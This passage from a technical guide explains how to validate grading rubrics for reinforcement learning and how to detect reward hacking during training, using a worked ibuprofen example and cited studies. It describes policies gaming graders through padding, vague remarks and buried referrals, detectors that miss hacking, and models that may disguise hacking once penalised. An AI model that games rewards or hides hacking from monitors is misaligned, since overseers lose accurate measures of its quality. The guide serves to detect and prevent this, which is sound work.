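| D. Ask a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | 4 of 5 | +0.6 | 0.90 |
| E. Get professional advice first | 2 | 4 of 5 | +0.6 | 0.90 |
| F. Exceeding the label dose | −4 | 5 of 5 | +1.0 | 0.80 |

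A negative ratio is a reason to reconsider a criterion, but not necessarily to delete it, since suggesting paracetamol could be useful without being essential. Five votes are also so few that a criterion would get at least four "essential" votes 19% of the time if every expert decided by tossing a coin.

Experts' votes are only useful if the experts can recognise a bad criterion. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, from the company Snorkel AI, describes a check that mixes in decoys, such as generic statements about quality and criteria from a neighbouring subject. A panel that rates "the answer is well written" or a criterion about antibiotics as highly as the kidney warning isn't telling good criteria from bad ones.

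The ratio measures each criterion separately, so it doesn't detect repetition. D and E both get +0.6, which is correct for each on its own. The Snorkel team also measures how similar the criteria's wording is, and its guidelines for human reviewers include a simpler test. A criterion is redundant if removing it would change how many points something earns but not what the rubric evaluates. By this test, E is redundant and B isn't, even if most answers that mention the kidneys also mention blood pressure.

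### Is anything missing?

Voting on a rubric's criteria can't reveal which ones are missing. To find omissions, experts should list what a good answer needs to achieve before they see the rubric, then match its criteria to their list. The Snorkel team has a panel propose weighted objectives from the task alone and rate how well each criterion serves each objective. Here is an invented list for the ibuprofen question, assuming that each criterion serves only one objective.

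| Objective | Panel's weight | Rubric's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about the kidneys | 25% | 25% |
| Warn about blood pressure | 20% | 20% |
| Suggest a safer painkiller | 15% | 15% |
| Recommend professional advice | 10% | 20% |
| Keep to the label dose | 15% | 20% |
| Warn against use while dehydrated | 15% | 0% |

The zero in the last row exposes the gap. The team also summarises the match in one number. If $W_j$ and $A_j$ are the panel's and the rubric's weights for objective $j$, and $M_j$ is their average, the number is

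$$1-\frac12\sum_j\left(W_j\log_2\frac{W_j}{M_j}+A_j\log_2\frac{A_j}{M_j}\right)$$

The summary score is 1 when the weights match exactly and 0 when they have nothing in common. For this table it is 0.91, which looks good even though the rubric ignores an objective worth 15%. Developers should therefore read the list as well as the summary score.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compares a model-written rubric with an expert's rubric for the same question instead of a list of objectives. It measures the share of the expert's criteria that the model's rubric misses, and the share of the model's criteria that match nothing in the expert's. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, though some may be useful criteria that the expert overlooked. Having experts write a rubric for every prompt would defeat the purpose of generating rubrics with a model, but a few dozen expert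 rubrics could show what the model tends to leave out.

Both methods depend on someone thinking of the missing item. A panel without a pharmacist or a kidney doctor might never mention dehydration, and the rubric would appear complete.

### Do the weights match what matters?

A rubric can have the right criteria and still give most of its points to minor ones. The Snorkel team checks for this by ranking the criteria by absolute weight and by content validity ratio, then correlating the two rankings. The correlation is +1 if the rankings match and negative if less essential criteria tend to carry more weight. For the ibuprofen rubric it is +0.62, so the weights roughly follow the panel's votes. The main mismatch is that criterion C carries more weight than D and E, although fewer experts consider it essential.

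Another measure, failure score retention, is the highest score an answer can keep after failing exactly one core criterion (one with a positive ratio). In the example this is 0.90, for failing D or E. But a real answer without professional advice would fail both and score 0.80, the same as an answer that recommends an overdose but meets every other criterion. That dangerous answer would also outscore answer 4, which earned 0.75.

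Retention is hard to interpret without knowing how many core criteria the rubric has. With $m$ core criteria, at least one carries no more than $1/m$ of the weight, so retention is always at least $1 - 1/m$. With 20 core criteria, retention can't fall below 0.95, however sensible the weights are. It is more useful to check whether the score left after each serious failure is acceptable.

The team applied these measures to 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computer tasks. It could calculate the rank correlation for 48 of them, and the average was only +0.195. The correlation was negative for 10 of the 48, meaning that those rubrics tended to give less weight to the criteria the panel considered more essential.

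However, the panel was simulated by GPT-5.5, which wrote five short expert profiles for each task, such as a paramedic and a heart specialist, and then voted in each role. When its votes contradict an expert's weights, either could be wrong. The ten rubrics also may not be a distinct group. Rubrics in this study averaged about 15 criteria, and a rank correlation over 15 items has a standard error of about 0.27. If the true correlation were +0.2 for every rubric, chance alone would produce about 11 negative values out of 48.

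### Can these measures identify a fault?

To test the measures, the Snorkel team introduced one fault at a time into the 60 expert rubrics, mostly by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of the criteria. The faults came from RIFT, a list of nine ways a rubric can fail, which the team had compiled from experts' comments on 85 other rubrics. The process produced 720 variants covering eight of the faults. A separate set of 105 variants covered the ninth, bad weighting.

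The table gives an invented example of each fault and the change that best revealed that fault. Each number is the average change from the original rubric, divided by the standard deviation of those changes.

| Fault | Example for the ibuprofen question | Clearest change |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Explains the kidney risk well" | Slightly lower relevance |
| No basis for checking | "Gives the correct maximum dose", with no dose stated | Slightly lower relevance |
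| Bundled requirements | "Mentions the kidneys, blood pressure and paracetamol" | Fewer criteria (−2.47) |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about dehydration | Fewer criteria (−2.30) |
| Too rigid | "Mentions the kidneys in the first sentence" | Lower content validity (−2.04) |
| Redundant criteria | D and E | More criteria (+2.30) |
| Easy to exploit | "Uses the word 'kidney' three times" | Lower content validity (−2.83) |
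| Wrong objective | "Explains how lisinopril was discovered" | Lower content validity (−1.85) |
| Bad weighting | Two points for the kidneys, five for paracetamol | Lower rank correlation (−1.98) |

A simple classifier used changes in 17 measures to identify which of the first eight faults a rubric had. It was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the task and the rubric.

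The comparison favours the classifier, because it was given the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original. A developer with a new rubric has no original to compare it with. The clearest sign of missing, bundled or repeated criteria was a change in the number of criteria, but a developer looking at a rubric with 8 criteria can't tell that it used to have 15. The team acknowledges that diagnosing new rubrics would require typical values from many other rubrics.

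Claude also reviewed the 60 undamaged rubrics and recognised only 18% of them as sound. It correctly identified the fault in about 62% of the damaged ones. It tended to say that rubrics had the wrong objective, so a developer who asks a model to find faults should expect many false alarms.

In the same experiment, merging several criteria into one raised their average relevance, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task. A developer who chose rubrics by average relevance would therefore favour merged criteria, even though graders often give full credit to an answer that meets only part of such a criterion.

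### Changing an answer and grading it again

A developer can take an answer with a known score, make one change and grade it again, because reading a rubric doesn't show how a grader will apply it. The table shows how answer 1's score of 0.85 would change if the grader made no mistakes.

| Change to answer 1 | Score should | Score with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the kidney warning | fall | 0.60 |
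| Delete the advice to see a professional | fall | 0.65 |
| Add advice to exceed the label dose | fall | 0.65 |
| Add a false claim about lisinopril | fall | 0.85 |
| Add three paragraphs on the history of painkillers | fall | 0.85 |
| Reword it without changing the meaning | stay the same | 0.85 |

The false claim and the padding expose gaps in the rubric. If a real grader still gives credit for the kidney warning after its deletion, the problem is in the grader or the wording of the criterion. Rewording the criterion and repeating the test can help show which is at fault. Deletion also exposes overlap, since removing one sentence about professional advice changes the verdicts on both D and E.

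#### Deleting what earned the credit

Fan and Yoon ran a deletion test on 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer. In one, it deleted everything the criterion required but kept the general remarks around it. In the other, it deleted only those remarks. The table shows how often the grader still gave each version credit.

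| Grader | Required content deleted | General remarks deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content removed credit in only 18% of cases, and deleting irrelevant remarks did so in 7%. Some of the original credits were probably mistakes, with nothing relevant to delete, but the test still finds an error in those cases because an answer that lacks the required content shouldn't receive credit. GPT-5.5 may occasionally have left a hint of the required content behind, so a person should check a sample of the edits.

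A deletion test shows whether credit depends on the right passage, but not whether that passage is true or whether the rubric should require it.

#### Inserting errors and padding

Insertions test whether the score falls when an answer gets worse. They are especially useful for negative criteria, which graders can score backwards. In a preliminary check by Han and Kim, one criterion was met only if the answer asked no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that an answer consisting of questions should fail, but marked the criterion as met. A developer could find such mistakes by inserting advice to exceed the label dose and checking whether criterion F lowers the score.

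*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why tests need insertions that alter the meaning as well as harmless changes. Seven models judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits, such as changes in formatting or word order, but changed after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim go beyond its evidence. A grader that gave every answer the same verdict would pass every test with harmless edits, so those tests alone can't show that a grader's verdicts depend on the answer.

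Exaggerating a claim by extending it to a new field changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, while removing a hedge such as "may" changed it only 21.0% of the time. A test of a medical rubric should therefore include subtle errors, such as changing "ibuprofen may raise your blood pressure" to "ibuprofen will raise your blood pressure", as well as obvious falsehoods. The models in this study didn't use a separate rubric for each prompt, so these exact rates may not apply to rubric grading.

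It can be hard to pad a claim without changing its meaning. The researchers had three people check whether each edit had changed what the claim asserted. They agreed too rarely for the results to be usable on the two kinds of edit meant only to add length. Early versions of the edits had included phrases like "as is well known", which sound like filler but make a claim of their own. A developer should have people confirm that padding adds no meaning before treating a grader's response to it as an error.

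A grader may miss padding even when the rubric has a criterion for length. Rao and Callison-Burch built a test of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations whose answers combine good and bad qualities, such as natural writing with false facts. One of its six criteria concerns length. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. The labels are synthetic, but training a policy with such a grader would do little to discourage padding.

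A test with few inserted errors also gives only a rough estimate of the grader's miss rate. If a grader catches all 30 inserted errors, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. The result covers only the kinds of error that somebody chose to insert. Automated attacks like RubricArmor's can test more kinds, but they can't cover every possible mistake.

### Comparing scores with something outside the rubric

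Unlike all the tests so far, blind comparisons by experts don't require the developer to know which content or changes matter. Experts see two answers to the same prompt, without the rubric or the scores, and choose the one they would rather give to a patient. The developer then counts how often they choose the answer with the higher rubric score. Both answers should come from the policy that will be trained, because the rubric will be used to compare that policy's answers during training.

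If the experts agree with the rubric on 70 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%. A sample of this size is enough to show that the rubric does better than chance, but not to choose between two similar rubrics. The 30 disagreements may be more useful than the percentage. If experts keep rejecting high-scoring answers for the same reason, the rubric probably lacks a criterion for it.

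Dhole and Agichtein test rubrics without collecting new expert judgments. They treat the physician-written answers in HealthBench as good. To get bad answers, they had a language model respond to the same questions while following rubrics written for unrelated ones. Grading with a separate rubric for each question picked out the physicians' answers more often than grading with general criteria, which often produced ties. But many of the bad answers must have been plainly off-topic, so the test only identifies very poor rubrics. A rubric that passes may still not distinguish a good answer from a padded one.

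#### Checking the outside measure

Developers can also test a rubric against existing collections of preferences, but the labels in some collections are surprisingly easy to predict. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features of the answers, such as length. These matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. In RewardBench, whose designers had tried to control for length, the shorter answer was correct 59.7% of the time. A rubric that matches 65% of preferences may therefore do no better than a rule about length. Developers should run such a rule on the same pairs and report both results.

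People also disagree, especially about subjective qualities. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) develop a rubric for emotional support conversations and argue that human ratings are too inconsistent to validate it, with a correlation of only about 0.45 between raters. They rely instead on evidence such as agreement between model families and the rubric's ability to reproduce a known ranking of models. On real conversations between people, rubric scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.40, or 0.15 by a measure that handles ties better.

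Human ratings can still be useful when the correlation between raters is only 0.45. If two raters measure the same quality with independent errors of equal size, a perfect measure of that quality would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.45} \approx 0.67$ with either of them, so 0.40 is not close to the best possible. Averaging several raters would raise the 0.67 limit. Low agreement between people is therefore a reason to collect more ratings per answer rather than rely on agreement between models.

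Examining criteria individually can reveal a problem that an outside comparison using only the total score could miss. For example, Huang and colleagues found that between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a 10-point scale, while the average over all nine criteria fell by only 0.32.

The best outside measure is often how well people make decisions after reading the answer. For the ibuprofen question, volunteers could each read one answer and then decide what to do in several situations, including one where they have been vomiting and are dehydrated. If readers of high-scoring answers decide no better than readers of low-scoring ones, the rubric isn't measuring usefulness to patients, even if doctors like the answers it favours. Such a study takes longer than collecting preferences, and its results may apply only to the situations it includes.

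### Selecting the best of many answers

A rubric can work well on ordinary answers and fail on the unusual ones that score highest. Since training favours high scores, it helps to check those answers before training. A developer can sample 64 answers to each of 50 prompts from the untrained policy, grade them all with the rubric, and pick the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Experts then compare each of these with another answer chosen at random from the same 64, without knowing which is which. They read only 100 of the 3,200 graded answers.

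Repeating the selection with smaller samples shows whether the rubric stops picking better answers as the number of candidates grows. Suppose rubric scores and true quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 4 answers by rubric score should then be about 0.5 standard deviations above average in quality, the best of 16 about 0.9 and the best of 64 about 1.2. If experts rate the best of 64 below the best of 16, something other than quality is producing the highest scores.

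When several answers to a prompt share the top score, experts should read all of them, because training will reward the bad ones as much as the good ones. If an answer that scores 20 out of 20 contains an invented fact about lisinopril, the developer has found a gap in the rubric without having to guess the error in advance. The experts' notes on these answers can also suggest new criteria, but the developer should then test the revised rubric on different prompts.

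This test measures the grader and the rubric together, so a bad winner could result from a flaw in either. Grading the winners again with a stronger grader helps show which. If the stronger grader also gives a bad answer full marks, the rubric is the more likely cause.

The test can only find tricks that the untrained policy already produces. A trick that occurs in 1 of 1,000 answers has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 3,200, but one that occurs in 1 of a million has only a 0.3% chance. Training can also gradually change the policy until it writes answers it would never have produced at the start.

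## How can one tell during training that score and quality are parting?

A habit that is too rare to affect a test of the grader before training can become common during training. Suppose the untrained policy seldom ends an answer with a long list of things to discuss with a pharmacist, so nobody has checked how the grader scores such lists. The grader misgrades 2% of ordinary answers and 60% of answers with the list. If 1% of answers contain the list, the overall error rate is 2.6% and the grader passes its test easily. If training puts the list in half of all answers, the error rate rises to 31%, even though the grader and the rubric haven't changed. The effect of a gap in the rubric can grow in the same way, because a missing penalty for padding does no harm until the policy starts to pad its answers.

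An earlier run is a poor guide to when score and quality will diverge in a new one. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models trained to write code and found that the step at which reward hacking took over varied substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs. How often the model hacked at the start did not determine that step either. Developers therefore have to look for signs in the run itself.

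### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that, unlike their panel, needs no grader. They compare the policy's answers when it can read the rubric with its answers when it can't.

At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer, once with the rubric in the instructions and once with only the user's question. Write $\ell^{\text{rubric}}$ and $\ell^{\text{plain}}$ for the two average log-probabilities per token. The self-internalization gap is the average difference over all $N$ sampled answers:

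$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell_i^{\text{plain}} - \ell_i^{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

An answer whose log-probability averages −0.90 per token without the rubric and −0.65 with it contributes −0.25 to the gap. The rubric makes each token about 1.28 times as likely on average, since $e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

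The gap estimates a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible answers $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Let $P$ be the policy with the rubric and $Q$ the policy without it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when $Q$ rarely produces what $P$ often produces. Because the sampled answers come from $P$, averaging $\ln P - \ln Q$ over them estimates the divergence. Dividing each answer's difference by its length gives a per-token figure, and reversing the sign gives $\Delta$.

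A toy case shows why the gap can reverse while the score rises. Suppose every answer to the ibuprofen question is a single token that states the kidney risk, makes a vague remark about organs, or does neither. The training grader wrongly accepts the vague remark.

| | States the risk | Vague remark | Neither | Grader gives credit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with the rubric | 90% | 5% | 5% | | |
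| Policy without it, at the start | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% | −0.80 |
| Halfway | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% | −0.24 |
| Late | 30% | 68% | 2% | 98% | −0.90 |

The halfway figure, for example, comes from $0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.3} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.1} = 0.24$. After the halfway point, the policy replaces real warnings with vague remarks. The grader's score still rises, but the policy's output moves away from what it writes when prompted to mention the kidney risk.

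#### How well it worked

In the four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the gap and the reference panel's score had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 over the course of a run, and they peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training score peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it in every run, so under the weak grader, waiting for it to peak would have meant training on after the panel's score had begun to fall.

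The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both curves rise steeply and then flatten, as almost any measure of learning would. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. In the medical runs with the weak grader, the gap peaked at the same step as the panel's score for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps early for the 32-billion-parameter one. Choosing the saved copy with the best gap lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by training score. Early stopping would therefore have gained little in these runs, but far more in the science run of *Rubric Dropout*, where the reference grader's score fell by more than 20 points. Each setting had only one run.

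The toy case assumes that the policy with the rubric stays the same, but training changes it too. If its answers got worse, the gap could close even though the answers written without the rubric had not improved. To check this, the panel graded answers written with the rubric at ten points in each of the two main runs with the weak grader. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine when it could read the rubric, about twice the highest score the trained policy reached without it. Longer answers don't explain the result either, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

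#### What it can miss

The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so there is no reason to expect it to detect what the rubric omits. A policy given the ibuprofen rubric isn't told to warn about dehydration, so the gap wouldn't widen if the policy stopped giving that warning. If a rubric requires too many disclaimers, the gap closes as the policy learns to add them.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' own medical run with the stronger grader, the gap kept closing until the end, which suggests that training should continue. But the panel, judging without the rubric, rated the final model from that run below the untrained model.

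### Other signs and what they cost

Several other checks can cover what the gap misses.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference grader with the same rubric | Credit that the training grader gives wrongly | Gaps in the rubric and mistakes that both graders make | One expensive grading per answer |
| Criteria kept out of the reward | Neglect of qualities that earn no reward | Qualities in neither set of criteria | Writing the criteria and one grading per answer |
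| Comparison with the untrained model, without a rubric | A fall in overall quality | Faults that the judge overlooks | Two comparisons per prompt, one in each order |
| Separate scores for each quality in the rubric | One quality falling while the total rises | Qualities without criteria and the training grader's mistakes | Almost nothing |
| Length, diversity and repeated phrases | Changes in style | False claims in normal-looking answers | Almost nothing |

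#### A second grader

The reference grader in *Rubric Dropout* costs about 20 times as much per token as the training grader, but the total cost depends mostly on the number of test answers. If each training step requires 1,000 gradings, 20 steps require 20,000 gradings from the cheaper training grader. Checking 1,000 test answers once with the reference grader over those 20 steps would double the grading cost, while checking 200 would add a fifth. As in the earlier comparison of two graders, the warning sign is one score falling while the other rises, however large or small the gap between them.

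#### Criteria that earn no reward

Scoring answers against different criteria can reveal a gap in the rubric that another grader using the same rubric can't detect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set has the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. The other has criteria that physicians agreed on, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

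The score on the detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with over 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text. The same model graded both sets, so a difference between graders can't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. The score on the physicians' criteria also fell, though by less, with a grader from the same family as the training grader, which suggests that this check can work even without an expensive grader.

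In a repeat with three training runs, the score on the physicians' criteria dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8 after 300. A developer who first checked at step 100 would have found the decline only after most of it had happened.

Held-out criteria are more likely to expose a gap between score and quality if they come from a different source and were written for another purpose. Setting aside a random tenth of each rubric would show whether the policy had learned only the rewarded items, but anything the rubric's writer overlooked would be missing from both parts.

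#### Comparisons without a rubric

A judge without a rubric can notice faults that nobody thought to list, but the result can depend on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers from the trained and untrained policies. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%, so the choice of judge determines whether training there appears to have succeeded or failed. Before relying on such a judge, a developer should compare its choices with experts' choices on a sample of pairs from the same field.

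#### Scores for each quality

The training grader's verdicts on individual criteria contain more information than the total score. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five groups: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. They tracked a separate score for each group while training Qwen3-4B.

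The total score kept rising, but the score for communication style stagnated, and the score on criteria about conciseness fell steadily. The total hides such a decline because a small group of criteria has little influence on it. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of chat answers, peaked at 70.8% and averaged 67.4% between steps 400 and 600, while the average answer grew 38% longer.

Xia and colleagues also checked whether overlap between groups was hiding declines. They put the groups in order, predicted each group's score from those before it, and tracked the part the prediction missed. By this measure, style and factual reliability both fell. The result depends partly on the order, and people have to choose the groups. The verdicts also come from the training grader, so a group can show no decline just because the grader scores it too high.

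#### Length and sameness

A sudden rise in length is a good reason to read some answers, but not to stop training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the medical training with half the length limit. The answers were 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria was 27.1, hardly better than the 26.0 with the full limit. An alarm based on length could therefore have failed to go off while nearly all of the damage occurred. Length can also fall as the rubric score rises, as it did in the run by Rao and Callison-Burch.

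A drop in diversity is another sign that is easy to measure. *Rubric Dropout* measured entropy, which is high when the policy's next token is hard to predict and low when the policy has settled on fixed phrases. Between steps 300 and 600 of science training, entropy averaged 0.295 in the ordinary run, 0.347 with dropout and 0.356 with Block Dropout. Only the ordinary run ended in repeated headings and placeholder lists. But entropy varies a lot from step to step, and it also falls when a policy learns a better format. A developer can get more specific evidence by counting how many answers share an opening, a closing sentence or a set of headings.

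### Testing detectors on planted biases

These signs are hard to evaluate because nobody knows exactly when hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by deliberately introducing a bias. Its test environment, CHERRL, adds the bonus described earlier for an irrelevant feature, so the researchers know what the policy will exploit and can track it.

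They date the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures both reach their thresholds. The first measure is how much the bonus adds to the average reward, with a threshold between 0.08 and 0.12. The second is the share of answers with nearly perfect scores that contain the feature, with a threshold between 15% and 30%. They try twelve pairs of thresholds and take the most common step. For the bias towards a particular format, the twelve dates range from step 301 to 443, so even with a known bias there may be no sharp moment at which hacking starts.

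Features that appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps were exploited early, between steps 68 and 116. Self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, was not exploited until steps 460 and 478. A developer might therefore watch most closely for habits that already accompany good answers, such as a friendly closing sentence.

The researchers then gave several detectors the training logs from the six runs with hacking. The logs included the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the score without the bonus. One detector, an agent built for this task, compares early and late answers and proposes a feature the policy may be exploiting. It then counts how often that feature appears at different steps to narrow down when it began to spread. A simpler monitor examines three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and evaluates each step separately.

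| Detector | Runs detected | Average error in steps | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 20 | $0.05 |
| General coding agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 33 | $0.06 |
| General coding agent, Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 | $1.56 |
| Simple monitor, Qwen3.5-plus | 3 of 6 | 72 | $0.003 |

Each detector's average error covers only the runs it caught. The simple monitor missed all three health runs. In one of them, the planted bias rewarded closing phrases such as "feel free to ask", which look harmless in any single answer. The problem is visible only when one compares training steps and sees the phrase spreading. Giving the simple monitor the scores didn't help.

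Such an agent costs five cents a run, so there is little reason not to try it. However, the detectors had the complete log, including late answers where the habit was obvious, and a developer wants to be warned while the habit is still spreading. All six runs contained hacking, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features were also easy to count, unlike a gradual rise in subtly false claims.

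Other detectors judge individual transcripts. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines examples from eleven public datasets. On its main set of open-ended tasks, off-the-shelf models rated a random hacked transcript as more suspicious than a random honest one 82% to 96% of the time. The four best models did worse on two sources, and *RH-Detect* identifies tasks with several rounds of tool use as the weak point.

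Even a good detector produces many false alarms when hacking is rare. Suppose it flags 90% of hacked answers and 5% of honest ones. If 1% of answers are hacked, only about 15% of the flagged answers are hacked. The share of answers flagged is more useful than any single flag, because it would rise from about 6% to 13.5% if hacking spread to 10% of answers.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for reward hacking in a model's internal computations and often finds signs of it there before they appear in the text. These signs come earlier within a single answer, but not necessarily earlier in training. The experiments use only one reward-hacking benchmark.

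Detectors of hacking should not be part of the reward. Deng and colleagues warn that intervening during training gives models an incentive to disguise their hacking. Penalising flagged answers may therefore reduce the number of flags without reducing the amount of hacking.

### A stopping rule with two signals

During training, a developer can track both the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader, and how often a judge that doesn't use the rubric prefers the current policy's answer to the untrained model's. The developer measures both every 50 steps on 300 prompts kept out of training, and pauses training if either is clearly below its best earlier value at two checks in a row.

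The margin that counts as "clearly" has to allow for chance. With 300 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 4.1 points, so a margin of 8 points is roughly two standard errors. For the gap, the developer can measure how much the value varies by repeating the sampling on one saved copy. This example uses a margin of 0.02. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the rule.

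| Step | Training score | Gap | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.50 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.52 | −0.38 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.61 | −0.30 | 63% |
| 150 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 61% |
| 200 | 0.74 | −0.22 | 54% |
| 250 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 49% |
| 300 | 0.83 | −0.23 | 41% |

The win rate is highest at step 100. It is 9 points lower at step 200 and 14 points lower at step 250, so training pauses there and the developer goes back to the copy from step 100. The last row shows what would have happened without the pause. The training score never falls, and the gap still improves at step 250, when the answers are no better than the untrained model's. This pattern is expected when the policy follows the rubric and the rubric omits something.

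CHERRL's definition requires both of its signals, which makes sense because both track the same planted feature. Here, either the gap or the win rate should be enough to raise an alarm, because they detect different faults and would never both have raised one in this run. Accepting either signal leads to more false alarms, but a false alarm only means a pause and some reading.

Fifty steps between checks may be too long at the start, because the score on the physicians' criteria fell so fast. Checking every 10 steps until step 50 would add four comparisons, or 2,400 calls to the judge if it compares each pair in both orders. If the win rate is below 50% from the first check, the developer has to return to the untrained model under this rule and change the reward before trying again.

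Once training is paused, regrading the answers from steps 100 and 250 with a reference grader helps show whether the training grader or the rubric is at fault, as it does before training. If the grader is at fault, Fan and Yoon's deletion test can show which credits it still gives when the required content is removed, and recalculating the advantages without those credits shows whether any advantages change sign. If the rubric is at fault, people should read the pairs in which the later policy's answer lost to find out what is missing.

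The developer chose the copy by its win rate, so estimating that rate fairly requires new prompts and preferably a judge who had no part in the choice.
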